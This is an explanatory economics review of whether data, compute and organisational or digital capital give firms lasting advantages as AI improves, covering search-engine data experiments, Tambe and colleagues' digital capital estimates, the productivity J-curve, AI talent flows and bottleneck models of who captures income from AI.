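The histories differed only slightly in length, with nearly five recorded searches per user instead of nearly three. If the result is right, a company gains from knowing more about each user as well as from having more users, and combining data from several services could be valuable. But Schaefer and Sapi didn't assign histories at random. Frequent users may search for different things, and the results for some of those searches may have improved faster for other reasons.

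Lei, Chen and Sen ran a randomised experiment with a small Chinese search engine that normally used data from the market leader for its search suggestions. Klein and colleagues report that removing that access reduced the click-through rate on suggestions by 4.6 per cent. The small company could adjust its algorithm afterwards, so this result is closer to the real effect of losing access than one from a test with a fixed algorithm would be.

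### Do better results attract more users?

Bing is much larger than Cliqz, and Allcott and colleagues find that it would gain less from having more data. They used Bing's internal records to see how the click-through rate on new queries rose as more people searched for them. Their estimates fit this formula, where n is the number of searches so far:

$$\text{click-through rate} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

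α is the starting rate, β (0.0056) is the value of more data and θ (0.946) controls how quickly returns diminish. Going from 1 search to 10 adds about 1.4 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2.0. The second gain is slightly larger, but it takes 9,000 more searches instead of nine. Overall, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

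This may be consistent with the Cliqz experiment, since both suggest that extra data helps most where a search engine has little, and Cliqz had far less than Bing. The Bing estimate has its own weaknesses, because it uses only new queries and has to extrapolate to popular ones. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

They also tested whether people care about better results, in an experiment with 2,354 American internet users. They paid some of these users to try Bing, and for part of that group a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. Those who saw the reversed results rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was too small to distinguish from zero, although the data can't rule out one of up to 9 points.

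The researchers combined the two parts and found that the feedback loop increased the effects of other changes in the market by only about 1 per cent. That would make ηε in the arithmetic above about 0.01, far too low for data to let one company take over. In their simulation, Google's share of US desktop searches would stay at 88.9 per cent even if Bing had all Google's click data, because most users would never find out that Bing had improved.

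Google's market share seems to depend more on people's unfamiliarity with the alternatives. Of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33 per cent kept it when the payment ended and they had to choose. Two-thirds of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. The study had potential conflicts of interest on both sides, as Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done consulting for Google's litigation.

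AI products could have a stronger feedback loop than search engines. A programmer may quickly notice when a coding assistant writes code that doesn't run, and a business can test several models on the same task before choosing one. If these customers respond more to quality than search users do, ε will be higher. η could be higher or lower, because search clicks are simpler feedback than a long conversation with a chatbot.

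### From clicks to language models

Language models have diminishing returns to data as well. Farboodi, Koh and Xia use a simplified version of a formula that computer scientists have estimated from training many models:

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{1}{D^{\beta}}$$

Loss measures the model's errors, N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and D is the amount of training data. α and β have different values from those in the search formula. If β were 0.3, a developer would need about ten times as much data to halve the second term.

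The first term falls only when the model gets larger, which takes more compute, so a company with excellent data and few chips may gain little from collecting more data. Leading developers may increasingly be limited by a shortage of good data instead, because the compute they use for training has been growing four- to fivefold a year, much faster than the supply of data.

The search studies are most relevant to the data that AI products collect from their users. The Cliqz experiment suggests that a new AI company might need only modest amounts of this data to handle common requests, but that an established one has an advantage with unusual requests. However, language models can often answer a question nobody has asked before by drawing on related text, so records of rare queries may matter less than they did for Cliqz. Klein and colleagues think user data may remain essential for new search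 engines even if they use language models.

Schäfer and Sapi's results may apply to AI assistants that remember their users. An assistant that has handled someone's email for a year could have information about their work that a better model would still have to learn. If such records also help the company understand similar users, each one would help it serve both that person and others. This is only a plausible extension, however, because the Yahoo data dates from 2010 and measures clicks on links.

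### Task-specific data and automation

Public text can teach a model a lot about insurance, but it probably won't include a particular insurer's rules for spotting a doubtful claim. Farboodi, Koh and Xia argue that this kind of firm-specific data determines which tasks AI can do well. Their examples include call transcripts, a law firm's past cases and a hedge fund's investment process. OpenAI reportedly expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their everyday work.

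In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the economy consists of many tasks, and either people or AI can do each one. AI's productivity at task i is:

$$\psi_i = f_i A_i^{\eta}$$

A is the amount of useful data for the task, and f reflects how much AI can learn from that data. The value of f may be higher for a task whose results are easy to check. η again measures the benefit of more data and is assumed to be between zero and one, so returns diminish. If η is 0.5, AI needs four times as much data to become twice as productive.

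Firms use AI for a task when it costs less per unit of output than workers do. Doing the task produces more data, which makes AI more productive at it and can make AI worth using for other tasks. Unlike in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data never loses value in this one, because the tasks don't change. That assumption may be reasonable for a surgical technique but less so for detecting insurance fraud, where people invent new tricks.

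How many tasks are eventually automated depends partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose data from one task is no use for any other. If σ is no higher than 1/η (2 when η is 0.5), the economy eventually automates every task, because even tasks with little data get enough use for AI to improve at them. If σ is higher, firms may keep shifting towards tasks with plenty of data, which then produce even more data, while people continue to do some of the other tasks.

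Data from one task can also improve AI's performance on another. Training on emails may help AI write advertisements, but probably won't help it steer a car. If a chain of such connections links all tasks, the model predicts that AI will eventually do them all, though progress may be very uneven. AI can improve quickly at a group of closely related tasks with plenty of data while making little progress in the rest of the economy, and the last tasks take a long time to automate.

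The argument helps explain why AI might do well at one task and badly at another that seems similar. But it is theoretical, and it depends on a task's economic productivity rising in a fixed way as a model's errors fall, which Farboodi and colleagues admit is a substantial assumption. It also treats data as a stock for the whole economy, regardless of which firm owns it. Task-specific data gives its owner an advantage only if competitors can't get something equally useful.

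### Which data gives a lasting advantage?

Public web text gives the largest developers little advantage over one another because they mostly have the same material. Licensed archives may give an advantage while the contract lasts, but usually only if it is exclusive. Neither kind of data seems likely to keep a well-funded competitor out for long, although a small company may struggle to pay for many licences. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, could make both kinds less scarce.

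The case that holding more data helps is stronger for records of how people use AI, but it is still uncertain. These records probably help a company most when it has few users, and less once it has seen most common requests many times. An established company may keep an advantage because it has seen more rare requests and holds longer histories of individual users. Evidence from search engines gives little reason to expect this advantage to keep growing by itself, because better search results attracted few new users. AI could be different if its customers notice quality more than search users did.

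Private records of customers and operations are the data most likely to give a lasting advantage, especially when they cover rare events or show how skilled people did a difficult job. A competitor can't copy these records from the web, and it might have to wait years for the same events to happen to its own customers. It can hire experts to write examples, but they may not remember the details that matter or be free to share them. The advantage will be smaller if the work changes quickly, or if models can learn the same skills from data about other tasks.

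The firm that owns the records may not benefit most from them. If it lets a software supplier train on them, the supplier can use what the model learns to serve the firm's competitors. The records must also be good enough to use. Spoiled-food claims are common, so Allianz's records of them probably give it little advantage over another large insurer. Decades of well-kept files on factory explosions would be much harder to match.

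## What is organisational capital, and which firms have it?

Organisational capital includes the routines and skills a firm needs to make use of its data and technology. For example, an insurer with decades of files on factory explosions can't do much with them unless its staff know how to find the relevant ones and use them to set a price. Building these routines and skills often costs much more than buying the technology. In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, a 2021 conference presentation, the University of Pennsylvania economist Daniel Rock gives the example of a company that installs software to plan and run its operations. It might spend $10 million on the hardware and software and another $100 million on reorganising its work.

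Much of that $100 million probably pays for people's time. If an insurer buys a claims system like Allianz's, its claims handlers will review summaries instead of reading every document, so they need training to spot the system's mistakes. Its engineers may also have to match up policy records from several old databases before an AI model can use them. A company that sells AI models can't do most of this work for its customers.

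### What firms changed when they bought computers

Companies had to make similar changes when they bought computers. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (1999) compared firms' use of information technology (IT) with how they organised work and how skilled their workers were. Firms that used more IT tended to have broader jobs for line workers, more decentralised decisions and more self-managing teams. Both IT and this way of organising work went together with a more skilled workforce. The managers surveyed also believed that IT had raised skill requirements and given workers more autonomy.

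To test this, the researchers first checked whether firms with more of one of these things also had more of the others. That could happen without any benefit to the firms, for example if consultants recommended both computers and teamwork to the same managers. So the researchers also checked whether the combination made firms more productive, and found evidence that it did. The published version of the study (2002) adds new products and services as a third change that complements the other two. Neither test fully rules out the possibility that well-run firms adopted everything early and would have done well anyway.

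Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) use case studies and statistics in *Beyond Computation* to argue that organisational investments largely determine what a firm gains from its computers. They add that these benefits are often intangible and unusually hard to measure. A firm's balance sheet includes its servers but usually omits the value of the processes built around them.

### Estimating the value of digital capital

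Investors may value assets that don't appear in a firm's accounts. In *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, Brynjolfsson and Yang (1997) used eight years of data on over 1,000 American firms and found that an extra dollar of computer capital was associated with up to ten dollars of extra market value. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, later put the figure at about eleven dollars. The computers alone can't be worth that much, because firms could then make huge profits by buying more of them. More plausibly, firms with many computers have also invested heavily in training, customised software and redesigned processes, and investors value these too.

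In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020) call such assets digital capital, which they define as whatever complements a firm's recorded IT assets but doesn't itself appear on the balance sheet. It includes training on a new system and redesigned processes that depend on that system. It excludes general education, which belongs to the employee, and brands that aren't linked to IT. Digital capital is therefore mostly the part of organisational capital that firms build around technology.

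Tambe and colleagues first used job histories on LinkedIn to estimate how many IT workers, the people who build organisational capital, each listed American firm employed in each year. Users include their past jobs, so the records go back to long before the site existed. Some occupations and firms are overrepresented, so the researchers corrected for this using government employment surveys and company reports. They mainly studied 277 firms with data for every year from 1987 to 2016. In 2005 these firms had about 57,000 employees on average, including about 3,200 IT workers.

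IT staff numbers have an advantage over hardware spending as a measure, because a firm can build a new process on old servers or rented cloud computers. The study's main calculations value each IT worker at $100,000 a year. The count excludes outsourced IT work.

The second step is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of a firm's assets contributes to its market value:

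$$V = \beta_P P + \beta_O O + \beta_{IT} L + \text{other factors}$$

Tambe and colleagues estimated how a firm's market value varies with its property and equipment, its other recorded assets and its spending on IT workers. Across 5,215 firms, each dollar of annual spending on IT workers was associated with about $14 of market value. The figure fell to about $9 when they compared each firm only with itself in other years. A firm doesn't own its staff, so they attribute most of this value to the assets that IT workers help to create. At $10 per dollar, a firm that spends $300 million a year on 3,000 IT workers would have digital capital worth $3 billion.

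They then repeated the regression for each year, adding data from the year before and the year after. The average firm's digital capital was worth about $5 billion at the height of the dot-com boom around 2000 and about half that a few years later.

### Hall's method for separating price from quantity

Firms can't have lost half of their training and processes in a few years, so part of that fall must have been in price. In *The stock market and capital accumulation* (2001), the economist Robert Hall worked out how to separate changes in price from changes in quantity. His method relies on adjustment costs, the costs of putting new capital to work. A new computer produces nothing until someone installs it, connects it to the firm's systems and trains people to use it, and doing this quickly costs more than doing it slowly.

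A firm will expand faster only if the capital, once installed, is worth the extra cost. The price of installed capital is therefore linked to how fast the firm is adding to it. In a simple version, with q for the price and K for the quantity, the two equations are:

$$V_t = q_t K_t \qquad\qquad q_t = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{K_t - K_{t-1}}{K_{t-1}}$$

V is now the value of the digital capital alone, and α measures how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion. A price of 1 means that installed capital is worth what it cost to buy or create, excluding adjustment costs.

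Suppose a firm had 100 units of digital capital last year at a price of 1, and investors now value its digital capital at 143. Tambe and colleagues' main estimates use an α of 3, which means that the price rises by three times the percentage growth in quantity. The quantity must then be 110 and the price 1.30, because 10 per cent growth raises the price by 30 per cent, and 110 × 1.30 is 143. The firm has only 10 per cent more digital capital, although the value of that capital has risen by 43 per cent.

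The next year's calculation starts from 110. The study sets the quantity for the first year at zero. Tambe and colleagues also tried other starting quantities, and halved and doubled α. Changing α changed how much digital capital firms appeared to have, but the pattern over time stayed much the same.

### How much digital capital there is, and who has it

The price of digital capital rose sharply in the late 1990s, peaked around 2000 and fell back. The quantity also grew fast during the boom, shrank for a few years after the crash and then recovered. The value of digital capital rose again after 2010, but the price stayed close to 1, so almost all of the increase came from growth in quantity.

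Tambe and colleagues' headline finding is that digital capital made up at least 25 per cent of firms' assets by 2016. In the body of the study, however, they compare it with physical capital alone, and find that it was 20 to 25 per cent as large. Property and equipment were about 29 per cent of these firms' recorded assets in 2005. If that share was the same in 2016, digital capital equal to a quarter of physical capital would have been only about 7 per cent of recorded assets. On the other hand, the 277 firms are mostly older companies and don't include Google, Facebook or Amazon.

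Digital capital was much more concentrated than other assets. Of the 277 firms, the half with the lowest market values in 2016 had accumulated almost none since the start of the period. The top tenth of firms had about 2.5 times as much as the next tenth, according to Luohan Academy's summary (2021) of a talk by the study's co-author Erik Brynjolfsson. The study's Gini coefficients appear only in a chart. They lie between roughly 0.6 and 0.8, and the coefficient for digital capital rose faster than those for other assets. These figures cover only large listed firms, so a Gini that included every small business would almost certainly be higher.

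Concentration rose fastest just after the dot-com crash. From about 2008, digital capital per employee stopped becoming more concentrated, so later increases came mainly from the top firms getting bigger. Most of the overall increase took place in one broad group of industries covering information, finance, insurance, real estate and professional services. Manufacturing and retail showed no significant change.

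Finance may be one reason the top firms pulled ahead. *The Intangible Gap* (2026) notes that firms can't pledge intangible investments as collateral and that these investments are riskier than physical ones, so outside funding is harder to get. A very profitable firm can pay for a reorganisation itself, while a smaller competitor might need a loan it can't get.

The method can't show how good a firm's digital capital is. In any one year, the regression assigns the same value to a dollar of IT wages at every firm. Two insurers that have always employed the same number of IT workers will therefore appear to have similar amounts of digital capital, even if one has an excellent claims process and the other has a series of failed projects. The results on concentration largely reflect which firms have employed many IT workers, and for how long.

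### Does digital capital make firms more productive?

If digital capital is real, firms with more of it should produce more from the same workers and equipment. Tambe and colleagues estimated its output elasticity at 0.034, which means that doubling a firm's digital capital would raise its value added (output minus materials) by about 2.4 per cent. For 1997 to 2000, when firms had accumulated more, the estimate was 0.093, or about 6.7 per cent for a doubling, but it is imprecise. When the researchers took account of research spending, the estimate for the whole period fell to 0.022, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The tests stop in 2000 for lack of later data on IT equipment.

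The study concludes that a firm's digital capital best predicts its productivity after about three years, but its results on timing are inconsistent. In the regressions that test the timing directly, the estimated effect is largest in the same year, at 0.019, and falls to 0.010 three years later.

Comparing changes over different lengths of time gives better evidence for a delay. Growth in digital capital over one year had hardly any relationship with productivity growth over that year, with an estimate of 0.005, but over ten years the estimate was 0.026. This would be expected if new processes take years to work properly. Errors in the data could produce a similar pattern, though, because they tend to obscure small yearly changes more than large changes over a decade.

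### Market power and optimism

All of this assumes that stock prices are a reasonable guide to what firms own. Investors might instead be paying for a firm's power to charge high prices, or they might be too optimistic. At Brynjolfsson's talk, Neil Thompson of MIT asked why the stock price should reflect the value of digital capital rather than just supply and demand for shares. Hall's method rules out market power by assumption, since it applies only to firms whose value doesn't come partly from a permanent monopoly.

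Hall's earlier work shows the danger of optimism. In *E-Capital*, published in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst, he argued that share prices rose during the 1990s mainly because firms accumulated intangible assets.

Tambe and colleagues argue that separating price from quantity deals with much of the problem. If investors become too optimistic, or if firms earn large rents on the digital capital they already have, its price should rise. The price did rise around 2000, but it hardly moved after 2010, so they conclude that firms really did have more digital capital. They also cite the link with productivity, which optimism alone wouldn't explain.

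This answer works well for a short boom but less well for anything that lasts. In the example above, suppose investors still value the firm's digital capital at 143 a year later. The equations then give a quantity of about 118 and a price of 1.21. If the value never changes, the quantity keeps rising until it reaches 143 and the price returns to 1. So if firms with many IT workers were more likely to have a lasting monopoly, the method would eventually count that monopoly as digital capital. The productivity test may not catch this either, because a firm that can charge more also has higher value added.

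A single overpriced company is less of a problem. Its share price would have little effect on its estimated digital capital, because the regression uses one value for IT wages across all firms.

### The productivity J-curve

The delay between building digital capital and benefiting from it can distort productivity statistics. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who do A$10 million worth of claims work a year. It takes ten of them off claims for a year, and five for a second year, to design and test a new AI workflow. In the third year everyone is back on claims, and the team does 20 per cent more work than before the project.

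| Year | Claims work done | Value of time spent on the workflow | Measured output per employee | Output per employee including the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A$10 million | None | A$100,000 | A$100,000 |
| First | A$9 million | A$1 million | A$90,000 | A$100,000 |
| Second | A$9.5 million | A$0.5 million | A$95,000 | A$100,000 |
| Third | A$12 million | None | A$120,000 | A$120,000 |

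Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year, even though the staff are working as hard as before, because the statistics count the claims but not the new workflow. In the third year the statistics overstate productivity. The insurer seems to get 20 per cent more from the same inputs, but it is also using the A$1.5 million workflow, which the statistics still leave out. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve because the graph dips and then has a longer rise.

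Luohan Academy reports that Brynjolfsson used the J-curve in 2021 to predict faster productivity growth in developed countries over the following years. But a dip in productivity is not evidence that a rise will follow, because a technology that will eventually raise productivity and one that never will can both start with a lot of spending and little extra output.

Early data on AI fit the first part of the curve. In *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (2019), an earlier version of the digital capital study, Tambe and colleagues found that investors valued firms' AI investments before these visibly affected revenue or productivity. Rock describes AI-related digital capital as having a high price but a low quantity, as Hall's equations predict for an asset that firms have just begun to build quickly. Investors' optimism would produce the same result. The 2019 paper also found that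 digital capital had begun to lose value faster as AI spread, so firms may have to keep rebuilding it.

### Where AI workers go

Rock (2022) argues in *Engineering value* that employing people with AI skills is a sign that a firm also has assets that complement AI, because technical workers are most useful where a firm has already accumulated knowledge for them to work with. His 2021 presentation supports this by showing that firms with twice as much digital capital as similar firms had about 7 per cent more AI skills four years later. In other words, firms that had done well at building systems around earlier technology were also building up AI expertise.

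*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to track workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It identifies AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms, then counts how many people left such a job at one company for a job at another.

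| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of firms' share of AI workers who moved | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| Gini coefficient for AI workers who moved | 0.602 | 0.785 |
| Top tenth of firms' share of other workers who moved | About 83% | About 83% |
| Gini coefficient for other workers who moved | About 0.885 | About 0.885 |

AI workers' moves became much more concentrated in a small group of firms, though they were still less concentrated than other workers' moves. Part of the increase may reflect growth in the number of AI jobs. The figures include only firms that hired at least one AI worker that year, and when there are few AI workers, most of these firms will have hired just one or two, so hiring looks evenly spread.

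Success in hiring AI workers also seems to build on itself. Li and colleagues estimate that an American firm that had hired twice as many AI workers as another went on to attract about 2.06 times as many new ones. In Southeast Asia the figure was 2.36. For other workers it was slightly below two in all three regions. The American effect is small, but it could add up over many years.

The leading firms changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how many workers they attracted and how well connected those workers' previous employers were. Each year, about 27 per cent of the American firms in the top tenth of this ranking dropped out of it, compared with under 10 per cent in the ranking for other workers. In Southeast Asia, 68 per cent dropped out. Technology companies such as Amazon and Alphabet took seven of the top ten American places in 2022, and JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General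 Motors took the other three. In Europe, two consulting firms, Accenture and Capgemini, ranked highest, followed by the manufacturers Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen.

Li and colleagues compared 136 firms that rose unusually far in the ranking with similar firms that did not. Over the next few years, the enterprise value (the value of shares and debt, less cash) of the firms that rose was about 10 per cent higher. Workers may have brought useful knowledge with them, or good prospects may have attracted both workers and investors. The gain in earnings was too uncertain to confirm, which again would fit either a J-curve or optimism.

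The data leave out the know-how of people who joined from universities, start-ups or companies in another region, and of existing staff who learned to use AI in their own jobs. They also end before most companies started using generative AI, which may depend less on specialists because anyone can instruct it in ordinary language.

Patents provide some evidence about firms outside the technology industry. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (2025) finds that a few of these firms produce most of the group's AI innovations, and that these few were already active innovators in other technologies. But they had lower market shares than other firms before their first AI innovation, and their shares grew afterwards.

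## Why do these assets become more valuable as AI improves?

Some firms already earn more than others because they hold more data, compute and know-how. Better AI widens that gap only if it makes these assets worth more, especially to the firms that hold a lot of them. Economists give two general reasons to expect this. Income tends to move to whatever stays scarce, and large firms can spread fixed costs over more customers. Chen and Meng use a model to add a third argument, about how AI uses these assets, which conflicts with the scarcity argument.

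### Income moves to what stays scarce

Suppose an insurer settles claims in two steps. AI software reads the documents, and experienced handlers decide the doubtful cases. The software then becomes ten times as productive, but the number of handlers stays the same. The insurer can't settle ten times as many claims, because the handlers can't keep up with the doubtful cases. More software would now add very little, so the insurer would gain much more from another handler.

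Economists call a step like the handlers' a bottleneck or a weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a formal definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo. Roughly, a task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the US economy around weak links. With only two inputs, a simple version of their production function is:

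$$Y = \left(X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + S^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here X is the software's work, S is the handlers' work, Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. In a competitive market, the software's share of income is (X/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). The exponent is negative when σ is below one, so the share falls if the software's work grows faster than output.

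The table shows what happens when X grows tenfold from a starting point where each input earns half of an income of 100.

| | Before | After, if σ = 0.5 | After, if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 182 | 433 |
| Handlers' income | 50 | 165 | 104 |
| Software's income | 50 | 17 | 329 |
| Handlers' share | 50% | 91% | 24% |

The handlers earn more in both cases, but they gain relative to the software's owners only when σ is below one. They must also stay scarce, which they won't if the insurer can easily train more of them or the software learns to decide doubtful cases. The same applies when the asset is claims records or a good workflow.

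Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be no higher than these estimates, which include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. However, the estimates are for machines and workers in general, so they support the argument about AI and data, or AI and know-how, only by analogy.

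### Is compute scarce or cheap?

The history of computers gives reason to doubt that the owners of compute will gain. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in US private business only rose from around 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, and Jones and Tonetti find that it has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so cheap that firms now spend a smaller share of their income on it while using vastly more. Households do the same, and they spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computers and software, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

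That share falls when computers get better at tasks they already do, as in the first case in the table, and rises when firms give computers tasks that people used to do. AI may be strengthening the second effect, at least for now.

Prices in 2026 fit this explanation, as AI's output became cheaper while the chips that produce it became more expensive to rent. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the price of a token, the unit developers use to measure the text a model handles, had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May. Yet customers were renewing leases on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60 per cent since its launch, according to Eastmoney's *Nvidia's earnings call: token prices fall, old chips' rents rise* (2026), a Chinese news report.

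Nvidia has an obvious interest in telling investors this, and the shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes an oversupply that appeared within a few weeks. Rents were volatile even during the shortage. Jeong reports that the hourly rent for an H100 moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days.

Other researchers expect people, rather than compute, to be the bottleneck. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) names talented people as the scarce input. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, Jones writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies the cost of having people check AI's work as the constraint. If these researchers are right, much of the income from scarcity could go to skilled workers rather than to the owners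 of chips or data.

Even within AI research, the answer depends on how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks: human researchers, compute for experiments, compute for training and good data. Some economists expect a shortage of data to hold AI back, but others argue that most progress in algorithms lets developers get more from the data they have.

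### What people spend on AI matters more than its price

A low price for AI's output doesn't by itself raise the rent on other scarce things. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows this with a model in which people buy three things: AI's output, a scarce good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Whatever they don't spend on AI's output, they divide between the other two in a fixed ratio. The total rent on the scarce good is then:

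$$R = k\,(M - E)$$

M is the economy's resources excluding the scarce good, E is what people spend on AI's output, and k is the amount they spend on the scarce good for every dollar they spend on everything else.

If M is 100, E is 40 and k is 0.5, the rent is 30. If the price of AI's output then halves and people buy only 50 per cent more of it, E falls to 30 and the rent rises to 35. If they instead buy three times as much, E rises to 60 and the rent drops to 20, because people now spend money on AI that they would have spent on other things.

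Recent figures look more like the second case. Kress also said that OpenRouter, a platform through which customers use many different models, was handling 3.5 times as many tokens a week as three months earlier. Even if the whole 60 per cent price fall had happened in those three months, spending on the platform would have risen by about 40 per cent. OpenRouter may have taken some of this business from other platforms, so total spending could have grown more slowly.

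AI's output depends on computing power, but owning a large stock of chips does not guarantee a lasting return. Suppose demand for AI's output is fixed and better software lets each chip do more. A firm can then produce the same output with fewer other resources, and in Song's model the rent on the chips falls towards zero, even though nobody has made any more of them. If chips instead put a hard limit on how much AI output people can buy, their owners keep earning a rent for as long as people want more than the limit allows. In one set of simulations, the rent fell from 64 to almost nothing without a hard limit and rose from 446 to 607 with one, in arbitrary units.

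### Spreading a fixed cost

A bigger business can spread the cost of creating an asset over more customers. If the asset costs F to create and c per use, the average cost per use over n uses is F/n + c, which falls towards c as n grows.

Suppose a claims workflow costs A$1.5 million to build and saves A$2 per claim. An insurer that handles a million claims gains A$500,000 after paying for the workflow. If better AI raises the saving to A$4 per claim, the gain rises fivefold to A$2.5 million. An insurer with 10,000 claims would save only A$40,000 even with the better AI, so it wouldn't build the workflow.

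*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that high development costs favour concentration. A developer has to pay to train a model before knowing what it will earn, and then has to keep paying to test and update it.

The argument is weaker if a small firm can buy the asset from a supplier that serves many customers. A small insurer can pay for each use of a model and so share the cost of training with the developer's other customers. It might also buy a standard claims workflow from a software company, though it would still have to connect its own records and train its own staff. Some AI costs also grow with the number of claims. Twice as many claims need roughly twice as much processing, so a large insurer's size gives it less of an advantage in the chips that run a model than in the workflow.

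AI could also reduce fixed costs. If coding agents could build the workflow for A$15,000, the small insurer would make a net gain of A$25,000. The fixed-cost argument therefore holds only if AI raises the benefit of each use without making the asset much cheaper to create.

### Assets that rivals can't buy

The management scholar David Teece developed a theory of who profits from an innovation that others can copy. As *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises it, the returns go to whoever controls the specialised assets needed to bring the innovation to market. The British company EMI, for example, invented the CT scanner, but other companies had the assets needed to sell scanners and took most of the profit.

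*Going Headless?* (2026) applies Teece's categories to firms that build AI products for one industry. It treats compute as a generic asset, which gives little advantage because anyone can rent it. A firm's own data is worth more, although the AI might work with someone else's. A firm is in the strongest position when its assets and a particular AI system depend on each other. An example could be the tests an insurer has developed for its claims software from years of the insurer's own mistakes.

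This is about an advantage over competitors, which isn't the same as a return on the asset. Owners of compute can earn a lot during a shortage even if renting it gives none of their customers an advantage over the others.

### Chen and Meng's two kinds of production

Chen and Meng try to show formally that AI raises the value of complementary assets. In their model, a firm with K units of these assets and L units of labour produces in two ways:

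$$Y = K^{\eta_0}L^{\gamma} + \delta A K^{\psi}$$

The first part is traditional production. The second is production with AI, where A is how capable AI is and δ is a constant that sets the scale. With labour unchanged, 1 per cent more K raises traditional output by η₀ per cent and AI output by ψ per cent. The effect on total output is an average of the two. If a is AI's share of output, the combined elasticity is:

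$$\tilde{\eta} = (1-a)\,\eta_0 + a\,\psi$$

Better AI increases a, which moves the combined elasticity away from η₀ and towards ψ. The elasticity therefore rises only if ψ is larger than η₀.

Chen and Meng calibrate η₀ at 0.142 but don't estimate ψ. If ψ is 0.5 and each kind of production accounts for half of output, the combined elasticity is (0.142 + 0.5)/2, or 0.321. If ψ is only 0.05, because a firm can use AI well without many assets of its own, the elasticity falls to 0.096. Cheap, widely available AI would then reduce the advantage of firms that hold a lot of K.

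A great deal depends on ψ, and the evidence for a high value is thin. Chen and Meng note that the top five AI labs spent more than $10 billion on compute in 2024. This shows that developing a frontier model takes a lot of capital, but not how much more an insurer would get out of AI if it had 1 per cent more data or know-how.

The answer probably depends on how a firm uses AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) sorts uses of AI by the assets they need. Adopting a ready-made generative tool takes little technical capacity, while a purchased data-analysis system still needs data pipelines and analysts. Training a new model takes large bodies of text, compute and research staff. Between these extremes, a law firm might use an ordinary language model to summarise cases from its own archive. It could be the first in its country to offer this, but competitors could soon copy it.

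Chen and Meng treat open-source AI as the case where ψ is low. ψ may be low for tools that work straight away, but a free model doesn't come with an insurer's claims records or staff who know how to use it. Free models could raise A for everyone without changing ψ much.

### A conflict with the bottleneck argument

In Chen and Meng's model, a firm's total output is the sum of its traditional output and its AI output, which makes the two perfect substitutes. A firm can replace any amount of traditional output with AI output, so it never faces a bottleneck like the insurer's shortage of handlers.

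Changing this assumption can reverse the result. Suppose ψ is again 0.5, the firm starts with equal amounts of each kind of output, and AI output grows tenfold. In Chen and Meng's version, AI's share of the value rises to 91 per cent and the combined elasticity rises from 0.321 to 0.467. If the firm instead needs both kinds of output, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, AI's share falls to 9 per cent and the combined elasticity falls to 0.175.

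When there is a bottleneck, complementary assets become more valuable in this sense only if they matter more in the work AI doesn't do (η₀ > ψ), which is the opposite of Chen and Meng's condition. Organisational capital, such as good judgement about doubtful claims, might meet this requirement. The chips that run the software seem less likely to meet it.

### From assets to profits

To work out profits, Chen and Meng switch to a simpler production function:

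$$Y = K^{\eta}A^{\gamma_A}L^{\gamma_L}$$

They now assume that η rises as AI improves. Each firm hires workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage. Wages then take a fraction γ_L of revenue, and profit is the remaining (1−γ_L)Y. Because the wage bill equals γ_L Y, the number of workers is proportional to output. Putting this back into the production function gives:

$$\pi \propto K^{\eta/(1-\gamma_L)}$$

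Chen and Meng set γ_L at 0.55. The exponent is therefore about 0.32 (0.142/0.45) before AI and about 0.72 (0.323/0.45) at their estimate of η after AI. A firm with ten times another's assets would earn about 2.1 times as much profit before AI and 5.2 times as much afterwards.

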